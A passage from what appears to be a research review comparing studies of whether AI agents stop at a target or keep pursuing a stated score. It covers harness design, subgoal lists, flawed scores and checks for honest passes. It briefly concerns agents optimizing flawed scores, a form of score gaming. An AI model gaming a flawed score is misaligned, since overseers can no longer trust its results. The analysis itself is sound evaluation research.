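| Starace and colleagues | Model, or only the harness in IterativeAgent | None, but IterativeAgent asked for work in small pieces | A larger budget, with stopping barred |
| Everitt and colleagues | Model | Subtasks set separately to measure ability | Encouragement to make more effort |
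| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Harness | None | Stopping at a target, which mostly succeeded for one quantity but often failed for two |
| Andon Labs, Vending-Bench 2 | Harness | None, but the agent could write notes and reminders | A flawed score, with no target |
| METR | Model, within the harness's limits | None | A flawed score, with no check for an earlier honest pass |
| Hägele and colleagues | Model, within its reasoning budget | None | None, but repeated runs reveal inconsistency |

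None of these studies raised a reachable target while leaving the rest of the task unchanged, and none lowered a stated penalty for computation. BioBlue's single-target task comes closest to showing a satisficer. No result passes enough of the tests to show that an agent was optimizing the stated score, because either the harness required the agent to continue or another explanation fits equally well.

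Only Anthropic's harness gave its agent a list of subgoals. In most of the other results, the model received a single overall instruction. A list could give an agent a clear place to stop, or it could keep the agent working for longer, as the planner's list seems to have done for Opus 4.6.
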